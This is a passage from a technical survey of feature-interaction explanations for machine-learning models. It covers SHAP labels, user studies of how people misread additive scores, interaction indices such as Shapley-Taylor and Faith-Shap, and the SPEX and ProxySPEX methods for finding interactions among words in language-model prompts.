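To test whether labels add information to scores, Oh explained 60 predictions from each of four random forests (models that combine many decision trees), using data on medical insurance, wine quality, Californian house prices and bicycle hire. Each SHAP score was for one feature in one prediction, and Oh looked for pairs of scores that had the same sign and were within 10 per cent of each other. The labels differed in 45 to 57 per cent of these pairs, depending on the dataset. Even when both scores were for the same feature, the labels differed in 36 per cent of pairs. For two wines, alcohol scored 0.170 and 0.175, but it was labelled standalone for one and amplified for the other.

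These percentages exclude inactive features and labels with a confidence below 0.8, which together made up about three quarters of the entries. They show that features with clear labels often behave differently even when their scores are equal, but they don't give a rate for all features. In a related test, a classifier given only the SHAP score predicted the label correctly 37 per cent of the time, while always guessing the most common label would have been right 47 per cent of the time.

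More detailed Shapley calculations can recover much of the missing information. Oh applied the same rules to Shapley interaction values together with the combined score of the remaining features, and identified the type of dependence correctly in 88 to 91 per cent of test cases, compared with 86 to 88 per cent using the four-input method. With interaction values alone, Oh could never distinguish redundant from gated dependence, while the four-input method identified about three quarters of those cases correctly. The new contribution is therefore mostly the set of labels, since other methods can supply the numbers behind them.

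The four-input method was slightly worse at identifying which pairs interact than interaction indices designed for that purpose. Oh trained three kinds of model on artificial data with known interacting pairs, then selected as many top-ranked pairs as there were true ones. With the four-input method, 86 to 91 per cent of the selected pairs were correct, compared with 91 to 95 per cent with the indices.

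The labels also depend on the threshold. At the default setting, labels for trained models agreed with labels for the true function 95 per cent of the time. With the threshold at a hundredth of the standard deviation, agreement fell to between 60 and 70 per cent, because small irregularities in the trained models were mistaken for interactions. When one feature was nearly a copy of another, one type of model mostly relied on the original, so the copy was labelled inactive in 72 per cent of cases. Correlation in the data is not enough to produce a label of "redundant", because the label describes how the model uses a feature.

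Smoking and body mass also interact in the medical insurance data, which makes it a good comparison with the invented table. Smoking's standalone effect averaged about $18,800 for the smokers examined. Its interaction effect changed sign at a body mass index of 30, the usual cut-off for obesity, averaging +$7,198 among seven smokers at or above 30 and −$8,804 among smokers below 30.

The negative figure means that smoking adds less to the predicted cost for thinner people than it adds, on average, for the background customers, whose body mass varies. When the figures are combined, smoking still added roughly $10,000 to the predicted cost for the lighter group, compared with roughly $26,000 for the heavier one. A single typical figure for smoking would be far off for both groups.

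Readers should check which definitions this result uses. *Beyond feature attribution* (Oh, 2026), posted in October, reports that smoking has almost no main effect in the same data. The August paper on the six labels had already traced an earlier finding of this kind to a rule that credited a feature with a standalone effect only if that feature alone matched the whole model's accuracy.

Oh did not test the labels with human readers. "Gated" may be easier to use than a negative interaction value, or it may be another technical term that people misread. Oh suggests studying whether the labels help people answer counterfactual questions better than scores alone.

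### What people take from additive scores

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about ordinary SHAP scores for a model that rated applications for a higher credit limit. All nine could say which features mattered most and whether each had raised or lowered the rating. But four also took the sign and size of a feature's SHAP score to show what would happen if the feature's value changed. One reasoned that three features with negative scores must have had values that were too low and needed to be increased.

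In an online study of 316 people by Xuan and colleagues, 54 saw SHAP scores with only a short note of explanation. They correctly answered 68 per cent of the questions whose answers were in the scores, and 49 per cent of all ten questions. This implies about 37 per cent on the questions where the right response was "cannot tell from this explanation". None of the questions concerned interactions, but the interviews contain a hint about them. All nine people interviewed assumed they could add up the effects of several changes when reading curves that vary one feature at a time. The researchers count this as a reading the curves support, but it is only safe if the features do not interact.

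In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) asked whether additive scores make people think they understand more than they do. Psychologists call this an illusion of explanatory depth. For example, people believe they know how a bicycle or a crossbow works until they have to explain it. The researchers ran one study with 40 people recruited through a university, who took part with a moderator on a video call, and another with 107 online workers, who took part alone.

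Participants played private lenders. They saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a risk of default predicted by a random forest with seven features. Red and blue shading showed how much each feature had raised or lowered the predicted risk, according to SHAP. Participants could also view other requests and try invented ones. They then wrote down how the model worked, made eight predictions about it and saw their results. After each stage, they rated their understanding from 1 to 7.

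| Average rating | 40 moderated participants | 107 online workers |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the SHAP scores | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing an explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After making the predictions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The scores raised the online workers' confidence at first, but it ended lower than it began. On average, they got 2.66 of the eight predictions right and the moderated group got 2.85, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. Confidence ratings did not fall while participants were making the predictions, so they had little sense of how badly they were doing. The ratings fell after participants learned that they had got most answers wrong, as one would expect. Writing an explanation brought a significant drop only in the moderated group, who spent much longer on the task.

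Neither of Chromik and colleagues' studies tested interactions separately. The highest point on the rating scale mentioned them, and they may have caused some of the wrong predictions, but the design cannot show how many. The best evidence comes from six participants who thought aloud in moderated sessions. All six realised that features interacted, one after noticing an unusually strong effect in the table, but they often over- or underestimated how much the interactions mattered. One concluded that "self-employed in rural areas are high risk" and missed that another feature also contributed. This looks like the simplification that Halford and colleagues predicted, in which people who cannot handle all the variables consider fewer of them. Some participants also expected effects to be monotone and called the model illogical when they weren't.

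A larger pair of experiments tested whether people grasp that the scores add up. Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, showed 546 people SHAP scores for predicted house prices. The first experiment had 267 participants and the second 279. Each person saw two of three displays:

- a bar chart with one bar per feature;
- a waterfall plot, which lines the bars up end to end so that they lead from the average price to the predicted one;
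- a force plot, which pushes the positive and negative scores against each other along one line.

For each display, participants answered two questions about which features mattered most, four about positive and negative effects, and three about additivity. The waterfall plot is designed largely to show additivity, yet people did about as well with the plain bar chart. They did worse with the force plot in the first experiment. Redesigning the waterfall and force plots for the second experiment brought no clear improvement. The additivity questions were hard with every display. According to the statistical model fitted to the first experiment, a typical reader of the bar chart had about an 87 per cent chance of getting a basic question right and about an even chance on an additivity question.

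The wording of the questions may explain part of this. One additivity question asked for the smallest set of features that would take the price above a given figure, and many people chose a set that was large enough but not the smallest. Another question, in the group on positive and negative effects, asked what would happen to the price if a feature increased. The right answer was "You cannot tell", but 91 per cent predicted a change. Collaris and colleagues suspect that people relied on common sense about houses, for example that more crime lowers prices.

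None of the nine questions tested interactions between features, and a good result on additivity would not show that people understood interactions. Participants had to add scores to find the combined effect of two features, or to decide which features would push the price past a threshold "if considered by the model". If features interact, adding their scores can give the wrong answer about the model. On a similar question about the insurance example, someone could add the scores correctly, get 2 + 7 = 9, and answer that smoking is enough to take the cost above 8. But the model's output for a smoker of normal body mass is 5.

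## Measuring interactions and dividing the output among groups of features

To show interactions, an explanation needs terms for groups of features as well as for single ones. Several methods produce such terms, and they can give different numbers, or even different signs, for the same prediction. The differences come from choices that an analyst has to make in roughly this order:

1. Choose the output scale, such as money, probability or log-odds. An interaction on one scale can vanish on another, so this has to come first.
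2. Choose what to put in place of a removed feature.
3. Test whether the features interact at all.
4. Choose an interaction index, which is a rule for dividing the output among groups of features, and the largest group it may include.

The insurance example stays in thousands, which settles the first choice.

### What replaces a removed feature

Most models cannot run with an input missing, so "removing" a feature means putting another value in its place. In *v*(*S*), the features in the set *S* keep their actual values and the others take replacement values. Sarpong and Commey distinguish three ways to choose the replacements:

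- A fixed reference takes them from one chosen case, as we did with the healthy non-smoker.
- Marginal replacement takes them from many other cases in the data, whatever the kept features are, and averages the outputs.
- Conditional replacement averages only over cases that share the kept values.

Marginal and conditional replacement agree in general only when the features are independent.

The first two rules can be unreliable when features are correlated. Suppose the insurance model also uses age and years of smoking, and the customer is 60 and has smoked for 40 years. Replacing the age with that of a 20-year-old produces an impossible customer, who has smoked for longer than they have been alive. The model will still return a price, but no training data constrained it, so any interaction calculated from it may only reflect how the model happens to extrapolate.

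Conditional replacement avoids such people, but it measures something different. Suppose a model returns feature A, and in the data feature B always equals A and both are 0 or 1 equally often. We want to explain a case where both are 1.

| Features kept | Marginal replacement | Conditional replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A only | 1 | 1 |
| B only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
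| Second difference | 0 | −0.5 |

The model never uses B, so it has no interactions. Conditional replacement still gives a second difference of −0.5, because knowing B is enough to know A. This method measures how much information the features provide about the output, and here the information from A and B overlaps.

Marginal replacement isn't always better, however. Models that return B, A AND B, or A OR B would all match the first model on every real case, and conditional replacement gives −0.5 for all four. Marginal replacement gives 0 for the first model and for the one that returns B, 0.5 for the AND, and −0.5 for the OR. It separates the AND and the OR from the others only by using cases where A and B differ, which never occur.

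There is a good argument for marginal replacement when the aim is to describe the model's own formula. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, prove that if a model has no interactions above some order, explanations of that order recover its parts under marginal replacement, even when features are correlated. Under conditional replacement, the guarantee requires independent features. Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, make the same distinction for curves that show the average effect of one feature. Analysts who use marginal replacement should still check how many of the altered inputs resemble real ones.

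A fourth rule uses a causal model. Someone who gives up smoking may gain weight, and neither holding body mass fixed nor looking up the body mass of non-smokers accounts for that. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) defines *v*(*S*) as the expected outcome when an intervention sets the features in *S* and the other variables respond as the causal model predicts. It also shows how to calculate interaction indices this way. The method requires a causal graph and enough information to estimate the effects of interventions. Witter and colleagues prove that it is enough to check this requirement for each feature separately, rather than for every combination. The method suits questions about what would happen to a person after an intervention, if the causal model is right.

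### Testing for an interaction

Friedman's H-statistic, a common measure of interaction strength, comes from Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*. It relies on partial dependence, which is the model's average output when we set one or more features to chosen values and leave the other features as they are in the data. If two features *j* and *k* do not interact, their joint partial dependence is the sum of their separate ones, once we shift each to average zero. The statistic measures how far this fails:

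H² = sum of (PD*ⱼₖ* − PD*ⱼ* − PD*ₖ*)² / sum of PD*ⱼₖ*²,

where both sums run over the cases in the data. H² is therefore the share of the variation in the joint effect that the two separate effects leave unexplained. Some software, such as the package described in R Documentation's *Interaction {iml}*, reports the square root, H.

Suppose the four kinds of insurance customer are equally common. The average cost is 6, so the centred costs are −4, −3, −1 and 8, and their squares sum to 90. The sum of the two main effects differs from each centred cost by 2, and the squares of these differences sum to 16. H² is therefore 16/90, or about 0.18, and H is about 0.42.

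In the crossover version, where the smoker with high body mass costs 4 instead of 14, H² is 1/5 and H is 0.45. The two values of H are almost the same, although high body mass raises a smoker's cost in one table and lowers it in the other. H shows that there is an interaction but not what kind. Because the statistic is a share, two features with tiny effects can have a high H.

Testing pairs can also miss higher-order interactions. In the sorting task where the answer depends on whether an odd or even number of features is present, the partial dependence of every pair is flat, so there is no variation to divide up. Friedman and Popescu give a similar test for triples.

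A trained model rarely has an H of exactly zero, because it also fits noise. Friedman and Popescu therefore generate artificial datasets without interactions, fit a model to each and see how large H becomes by chance. They test the whole model instead of its individual rules. One reason to do this, given in *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles with R Package pre* (2017), is that a rule that mentions several features may only reflect the main effects of correlated features. Calculating H can be slow. According to the textbook chapter *Feature Interaction*, one pair of features can require 2*n*² model predictions for *n* cases, or two million for a thousand cases, and using a sample to save time makes H less stable.

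### Why the division into main effects and interactions is not unique

A functional decomposition writes a model as a constant, plus a function of each feature, plus a function of each pair, and so on:

*f*(*x*) = *f*₀ + Σ *fᵢ*(*xᵢ*) + Σ *fᵢⱼ*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*) + …

We can write any model like this if we allow terms of all orders, but usually in many ways. For the insurance model, the following formula gives the same four costs for any numbers *p* and *q*:

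cost = (2 − 8*pq*) + (3 + 8*q*)*s* + (1 + 8*p*)*b* + 8(*s* − *p*)(*b* − *q*).

When *p* and *q* are both 0, this is the original formula. When both are ½, smoking's main effect is 7, as it was when we measured from the average. When *q* is −3/8, smoking's main effect is 0.

Lengerich and colleagues prefer the functional ANOVA, a convention that requires every row and column of an interaction table to average zero. They subtract each row's average from the table and add it to the matching main effect, then do the same for the columns. They repeat both steps if necessary, but one round is enough for the insurance model when each type of customer is equally common.

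| Interaction term for | At the start | After the rows | After the columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-smoker, normal body mass | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Non-smoker, high body mass | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Smoker, normal body mass | 0 | −4 | −2 |
| Smoker, high body mass | 8 | 4 | 2 |

Neither step changes any prediction. The first moves 4 into smoking's main effect, raising it from 3 to 7. The second adds 2 to the main effect for high body mass and subtracts 2 from the one for normal body mass, which widens the gap between them from 1 to 5.

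The averages depend on how common each type of customer is. If smoking and body mass are independent, smoking's main effect is 3 plus 8 times the share of customers with high body mass. The effect is 3.8 if that share is 10 per cent and 10.2 if it is 90 per cent. An insurer that used the same model in another country could therefore report a different main effect of smoking without changing any prices.

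Lengerich and colleagues found that this matters for real models. In one model of Californian house prices, the interaction between latitude and longitude seemed to put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean until they moved the main effects out of the interaction. They also trained models to imitate COMPAS, a system that predicts reoffending and informs bail decisions. In those models, the size and sometimes the sign of a main effect depended on the type of model, whether they had moved the effects, and the distribution of defendants they assumed. An auditor who relied on a main effect alone could therefore be wrong about whether such a system treats a group unfavourably.

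They recommend using the true distribution of the data, which analysts can only estimate. The lecture notes *Lecture 10* list drawbacks of the usual choices: equal weights ignore the data, the full distribution brings in correlations, and a third option assumes that features are independent. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2023), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, propose another convention that makes a feature's main effect match its partial dependence plot apart from a constant. Measuring from a fixed reference case is easier to interpret than any average for a customer who wants to know what a single change would do.

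### Möbius terms

Möbius terms, also called Harsanyi dividends, measure everything from the case where all features are removed. The term for a group *S* is what remains of its output after subtracting the terms of all smaller groups inside it, including the constant. As a formula, it is

*m*(*S*) = Σ (−1)^(|*S*| − |*T*|) *v*(*T*),

where the sum runs over every set *T* contained in *S*, from the empty set to *S* itself. For a pair, this is the second difference.

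In the table that adds age to the insurance example, the older smoker with high body mass costs 31 and the reference customer costs 2. The Möbius terms for the difference of 29 are:

- 3 for smoking, 1 for high body mass and 2 for being 50 or over;
- 8 for smoking with high body mass, 2 for smoking with age and 1 for high body mass with age;
- 12 for all three.

Each cell of the table is exactly 2 plus the sum of the terms whose factors are all present for that customer. Splitting each term equally among its features and adding up each feature's shares gives the Shapley values.

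The drawback of giving each group of features its own term is the number of terms. Three features have seven terms besides the constant, and 20 features have more than a million. Interaction indices therefore set a maximum group size and divide the terms for larger groups among the groups that remain.

### A three-feature AND explained with pairs

The choice of index matters when the model has an interaction of higher order than the explanation allows. The simplest example is a three-feature AND, which outputs 1 when all three features are present and 0 otherwise. Its only nonzero Möbius term is the one for the triple, which equals 1. If the explanation has no terms above pairs, the index has to divide that 1 among the three single features and the three pairs.

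The Shapley interaction index averages a pair's second difference over the possible settings of the other features. It treats the pair as one player, puts the players in random order and takes the second difference with whatever comes before the pair present. In general, the value for a group *S* is the sum, over all sets *T* of the other features, of

|*T*|! (*d* − |*T*| − |*S*|)! / (*d* − |*S*| + 1)! × Δ*ₛ*(*T*),

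where *d* is the number of features and Δ*ₛ*(*T*) is the second difference, or its higher-order equivalent, with *T* present. In the AND, a pair's second difference is 0 if the third feature is absent and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 if it is present. The third feature comes before the fused pair in half of the orders, so each pair gets ½. The single features have their Shapley values of ⅓, and everything together adds up to 2½ instead of 1.

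Bordt and von Luxburg's n-Shapley values, where *n* is the maximum order of interaction, correct the total. The method starts from Shapley values and adds interactions one order at a time, adjusting the lower-order terms at each step. When *n* = 2, each feature's value is its Shapley value minus half the interaction value of every pair it belongs to. In the AND example, that is ⅓ − ½(½ + ½) = −⅙. The three pairs and three features now add up to 3 × ½ − 3 × ⅙ = 1.

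*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) keeps higher-order interactions out of the lower terms. Groups below the maximum order get their Möbius terms, so each single feature gets 0. To score a pair, the method puts all the features in random order, treats those that come before both members as present, and averages the pair's second difference over the orders. The third feature comes first in a third of the orders, so each pair gets ⅓, and the three pairs add up to 1.

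*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) uses weighted least squares to choose the terms whose sums come closest to the true outputs over all sets of features. The sums must match the output exactly when no features are present and when all are. If each single term is *a* and each pair term is *c*, matching the full output means 3*a* + 3*c* = 1, so *c* = ⅓ − *a*. The explanation gives *a* with one feature present and 2*a* + *c* = *a* + ⅓ with two. The true output is 0 in both cases, and the two cases have equal weight when there are three features, so we minimise *a*² + (*a* + ⅓)². This gives *a* = −⅙ and *c* = ½, the same as for n-Shapley values.

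The two methods can give different values. In an AND of four features, n-Shapley values give each pair ⅓ and each single feature −¼, while Faith-Shap gives them 3/10 and −⅕, respectively.

| Method | Property it preserves | Each pair | Each single feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius terms | The terms reproduce the output for every set of features | 0 (the triple gets 1) | 0 |
| Shapley interaction index | A pair's value is the change in one feature's Shapley value when the other goes from always absent to always present | ½ | ⅓ |
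| n-Shapley values | The terms add up to the output, and the highest-order terms equal the Shapley interaction index | ½ | −⅙ |
| Shapley-Taylor index | The terms add up to the output, and higher-order interactions affect only the highest-order terms | ⅓ | 0 |
| Faith-Shap | The terms add up to the output and fit the outputs for all other sets as closely as possible | ½ | −⅙ |

Dhamdhere and colleagues' paper prints a correction of −⅓ for the single features in an example equivalent to this one, but the paper's own formula gives −⅙.

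### What the negative single effects mean

Any feature alone leaves the output at 0, and removing one from the full set lowers the output from 1 to 0. But a reader who sees −⅙ beside a feature will probably conclude, wrongly, that the feature lowers the output and that removing it would raise the output. The reader may also misread the ½ beside a pair as meaning that two features raise the output without the third.

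The three pairs together contribute 1½, which is ½ too much, and the negative single terms correct this by subtracting ½. We can see how well this works by adding up the terms for each number of features present.

| Features present | True output | n-Shapley values and Faith-Shap | Shapley-Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 0 | −⅙ | 0 |
| Two | 0 | ⅙ | ⅓ |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

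Shapley-Taylor is exactly right for single features but less accurate than the other two methods for pairs. Its squared errors over the six partial sets sum to ⅓, compared with ⅙ for each of the other two methods. No explanation that includes only single features and pairs can be right in every row.

If we leave out the three-way term of 12 in the insurance example, each method divides that 12 in the same proportions as in the AND.

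| | Möbius terms | n-Shapley values and Faith-Shap | Shapley-Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| High body mass | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Age 50 or over | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Smoking and high body mass | 8 | 14 | 12 |
| Smoking and age | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| High body mass and age | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| All three | 12 | not shown | not shown |

Every column adds up to 29. High body mass alone raises the reference cost from 2 to 3, and age alone raises it from 2 to 4. For the customer whose cost is being explained, reaching a normal body mass would cut the cost from 31 to 9. But in the middle column, high body mass seems to make insurance cheaper and age seems not to matter.

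A reader can estimate that saving of 22 from the table only by adding every term that includes high body mass. The Möbius terms add up to exactly 22, the n-Shapley values and Faith-Shap terms to 20, and the Shapley-Taylor terms to 18. So the middle column is better than the right-hand one for this question, despite its misleading −1. An explanation that uses such values should include an instruction to add up the terms, and should not label the single-feature terms "main effects".

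### Choosing an index and a maximum order

Each index looks bad on some examples. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider a majority vote among three features, where the output is 1 if at least two are present. The Shapley interaction index gives every pair 0, because the second difference is 1 without the third feature and −1 with it. An n-Shapley explanation limited to pairs therefore gives each feature ⅓ and shows no interactions. Shapley-Taylor gives the single features 0 and each pair ⅓, which attributes the whole output to interactions. Dhamdhere and colleagues find this more intuitive, but its total squared error is twice as large, because it predicts only ⅓ when two features are present and the true output is 1.

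Tsai and colleagues give an opposing example. Eleven people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each contributes 1, but every pair loses 0.2 through poor cooperation, so the full team produces 11 − 55 × 0.2 = 0. One person alone also produces 0, so every Shapley-Taylor value is 0, although a team of five would produce 3. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.191, close to the 1 and −0.2 used to construct the example.

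The choice of interaction index should depend on what the reader will do with the explanation. Shapley-Taylor suits someone who wants to know how changing one feature alone from the reference case affects the output. Faith-Shap suits someone who will add up terms to predict the output for many combinations of features. These recommendations follow from the mathematics, and experiments with readers might not support them.

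n-Shapley values, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap stop disagreeing once the maximum order reaches the highest order of interaction in the model. All three then equal the Möbius terms, provided that the analyst uses marginal replacement or the features are independent. To check whether the maximum order is high enough, the analyst can calculate n-Shapley values at successive orders and see whether the lower terms change. In the AND, the value of a single feature goes from ⅓ to −⅙ to 0 as the maximum order rises from one to three. Such changes show that the values in the shorter explanations included parts of interactions that had no terms of their own.

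Higher-order interactions are also harder to measure. Bordt and von Luxburg tried to recover pure interactions from a checkerboard pattern, using between 100 and a million samples. They could measure a three-way interaction precisely but could only detect a seven-way one. With small samples, their estimates also included lower-order effects that did not exist.

A model with many high-order terms can still have a simple explanation that doesn't use those terms. Bordt and von Luxburg found very high-order interactions in nearest-neighbour classifiers, which decide a case by looking at the most similar known cases. Showing someone those similar cases explains the decision. These classifiers also tended to be less accurate than additive models, so models with high-order interactions are not always more accurate.

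### Dividing an interaction between its members

Some questions require dividing an interaction among the features involved, such as how much one feature changes another feature's score. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) measure this in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* by keeping the second feature present, treating its score as the output to explain, and calculating the first feature's Shapley value for that score.

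If the scores are themselves Shapley values, the influence is the same in both directions and the two add up to the pair's Shapley-Taylor value, so an analyst who uses Shapley values gains nothing by separating the directions. The two influences can differ for methods based on gradients, such as integrated gradients, which adds up the model's slope along a straight line from the reference case to the actual one. For the function *x* + *xy*², with a reference of zero, *y*'s influence on *x*'s score is a third of *xy*², and *x*'s influence on *y*'s score is two thirds of *xy*². The difference arises because *y* is squared, so it shouldn't be read as a causal direction. Baniecki and colleagues' method is most useful to someone who already explains a neural network with gradients or attention and wants to know why a score came out as it did. For example, in a small network that adds integers,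 one such method gave one positive and one negative score to a minus sign and the number after it.

Someone who has been refused a loan wants to know instead how much each of several changes would contribute to getting it. In *Aumann-SHAP*, Belahcen and Mussard (2026) calculate Möbius terms for the move from the applicant's current details to details that would secure the loan. This is the right comparison here because an average over other applicants is little guide to this applicant's options. They then break each change into small steps and credit each feature according to how the interaction grows along the way, rather than splitting each interaction equally, as is usual. With the interaction *xy*² and both features going from 0 to 1, the shares of *x* and *y* approach one third and two thirds as the steps get smaller.

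On a German credit dataset, this changed the ranking of features in 12.3 per cent of cases, so an equal split usually gave the same ranking. The small steps also make less sense for a change that happens all at once, such as opening a bank account. An applicant choosing between two changes may not need the interaction divided at all, because the predicted results of making each change alone and both together would show whether either is worth making alone.

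## Finding interactions among hundreds of inputs

With two or three features, an analyst can compute the model's output for every combination and work out every interaction from those outputs. But a prompt for a language model may contain hundreds of words. One hundred inputs have 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and about 75 million groups of five. There are about 10³⁰ ways to keep some of the hundred and remove the rest, and testing each one takes a separate call to the model.

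Finding interactions among hundreds of inputs requires an assumption about the model's structure. Describing a model's outputs on every subset of its inputs can take as many independent terms as there are subsets, so without some structure, the outputs already computed would give no information about the others. Methods that work at this scale assume that only a few interactions matter, that each involves few inputs, or that the interactions follow a pattern that makes them easier to find. These methods can fail on models that don't fit their assumptions.

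### What a Fourier term means

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, and Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, search for interactions by estimating Fourier terms. The Fourier term for a group *T* is an average over the outputs for all subsets *S* of the *n* inputs. An output counts as positive if an even number of the group's members are present and as negative if an odd number are:

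*F*(*T*) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ (−1)^|*S* ∩ *T*| *v*(*S*).

The insurance model with two features has four of these terms.

| Group | Fourier term | Möbius term |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 6 | 2 |
| Smoking | −3.5 | 3 |
| High body mass | −2.5 | 1 |
| Both features | 2 | 8 |

Apart from the signs, the Fourier terms are the numbers we got earlier by measuring from the average customer. Smoking has a negative term even though it raises the cost, because outputs with smoking present get the minus sign. Someone who saw −3.5 beside "smoking" would probably conclude that smoking lowers the cost, so Fourier terms need converting before anyone reads them. According to Kang and colleagues, the Möbius term for a group is (−2) to the power of the group's size, times the sum of the Fourier terms for that group and every larger group containing it. For smoking this gives −2 × (−3.5 + 2) = 3, and for the pair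 it gives 4 × 2 = 8.

Multiplying only the group's own Fourier term by the same power gives the Banzhaf interaction index, which averages the group's interaction equally over all settings of the other inputs. Butler and colleagues print the multiplier as −2 for groups of every size, which would give −4 instead of 8 for the pair, so Kang and colleagues' formula is the one to use.

Fourier terms average over all the outputs, so small errors stay small. A Möbius term for ten inputs instead adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs, so their errors can accumulate.

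### How SPEX finds the large terms

SPEX treats the search as a problem of decoding a noisy message. It has four steps.

1. Make copies of the prompt with some inputs replaced by a placeholder, and record a number for each copy. For a classifier, the number is the score for one class. For generated text, it measures how likely the model is to produce its original answer from the masked prompt.
2. Choose the masks so that the terms fall into bins. SPEX draws eight random masks, combines them in all 256 possible ways and applies a Fourier transform to the 256 outputs. Each result is a sum of many of the original terms. If few terms are large, many of these bins will contain only one large term. SPEX does this three times with different random masks.
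3. Work out which group each large term belongs to. SPEX repeats the masks with selected inputs flipped, so that it masks them where it had kept them and keeps them where it had masked them. A term changes sign if its group contains an odd number of the flipped inputs.
4. Subtract each identified term from all the bins it fell into. This may leave a single large term in a bin that had two, so SPEX repeats the decoding until it finds nothing new.

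In a simple example of the third step, a term involves only one of seven inputs, and three flips are enough to identify which one. The first flip changes inputs 4, 5, 6 and 7, the second changes 2, 3, 6 and 7, and the third changes 1, 3, 5 and 7. If the term changes sign the first and third times but not the second, it must involve input 5.

Groups of several inputs need more flips, and small terms in the same bin can make some signs wrong. SPEX therefore chooses its flips using a BCH code, an error-correcting code developed for digital communications. With the paper's settings, decoding always works if the number of inputs in the group plus the number of wrong signs is at most five.

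For 100 inputs, SPEX uses 40 flips as well as the unflipped masks, so it needs 3 × 256 × 41 = 31,488 model calls. For 1,000 inputs it needs 43,008, which is 37 per cent more, although the number of possible groups of five inputs grows by a factor of about 100,000.

### How well the terms predict masked prompts

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on 160 film reviews, 100 questions from DROP and 100 from HotpotQA. DROP questions require counting, adding or sorting facts in a passage, and HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. The inputs were words, except in HotpotQA, where they were sentences. A small classifier, DistilBERT, rated the reviews, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered the questions.

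The main measure was faithfulness, meaning how well the recovered terms predict the model's output on 10,000 new random masks. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average output. The additive column below shows the better score from LIME, which fits a simple additive model to the masked outputs, and Banzhaf values.

| Data | Length | SPEX | Best additive method | Average number of terms found |
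|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.68 | 150 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | 82 |
| DROP | 128–255 words | 0.67 | 0.43 | 59 |
| DROP | 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.44 | 57 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | 73 |

The comparison is unfair to SHAP, which often scored below zero, because Shapley values have to add up to the full output and aren't fitted to predict outputs for masked inputs. When inputs were short enough to list every pair, this approach worked about as well as SPEX. It scored 0.90 on reviews of 32–63 words, and 0.59 to SPEX's 0.57 on HotpotQA questions with 32–63 sentences. The main advantage of SPEX is that it still works when listing every pair would take too much computation.

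A faithfulness score such as 0.48 means that the terms miss about half of the variation in the output. Even a high score mostly reflects how well the terms fit prompts with about half their words missing, because a random mask of a 100-word prompt nearly always keeps between 35 and 65 words. It is weaker evidence about the effect of deleting one word. Kang and colleagues partly address this by starting from the full prompt and removing the inputs that each method rates as most influential. On long inputs, removing the inputs chosen by SPEX changed the output more than removing those chosen by the additive methods.

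A more convincing check is to change the prompt and see whether the model responds as the interaction implies. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered incorrectly 92 per cent of the time. SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX found a negative interaction among both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever".

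In *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) report that replacing "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference to the failure rate, but replacing all four words with synonyms brought it close to zero. This supports explaining the failures by the interaction among the words rather than by their separate scores. Showing that all four words were necessary would also require replacing them two and three at a time.

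### How ProxySPEX uses hierarchy

Tens of thousands of calls are too many for a large model. Butler and colleagues reduced the number using a pattern they found in SPEX's results. When a group of inputs had a large Fourier term, the smaller groups inside it usually did too. To measure this, they dropped one input at a time from the group for each of the largest terms and checked whether the remaining group's term was also among the largest. On film reviews and captioned images, it was more than 80 per cent of the time.

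This pattern comes partly from the Fourier terms themselves. In the three-feature AND, only the triple has a nonzero Möbius term, but all eight Fourier terms, from the constant to the triple, are ⅛ in size, which makes a perfect hierarchy. The pattern is useful for searching, but it does not mean the smaller groups have effects of their own.

ProxySPEX masks each input with a probability of one half and records the language model's outputs. It then fits gradient-boosted trees to those outputs. These are a series of small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of those before it. The trees approximate the language model and take almost no compute to query. They suit hierarchical interactions because they grow one split at a time. After a split on one word has improved the predictions, the next split can find a second word that matters only when the first is present.

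ProxySPEX then calculates the Fourier terms exactly from the trees, working up from the leaves. At each split, half the sum of the two branches' terms gives the terms without the splitting feature, and half their difference gives the terms with it. For example, suppose a tree splits the insurance customers by smoking and then by body mass. Among non-smokers, the costs of 2 and 3 give a constant of 2.5 and a body-mass term of −0.5. Among smokers, 5 and 14 give 9.5 and −4.5. Half the sum of the two body-mass terms is −2.5, the overall term for body mass. Half their difference is (−0.5 + 4.5)/2 = 2, the term for smoking and body mass together.

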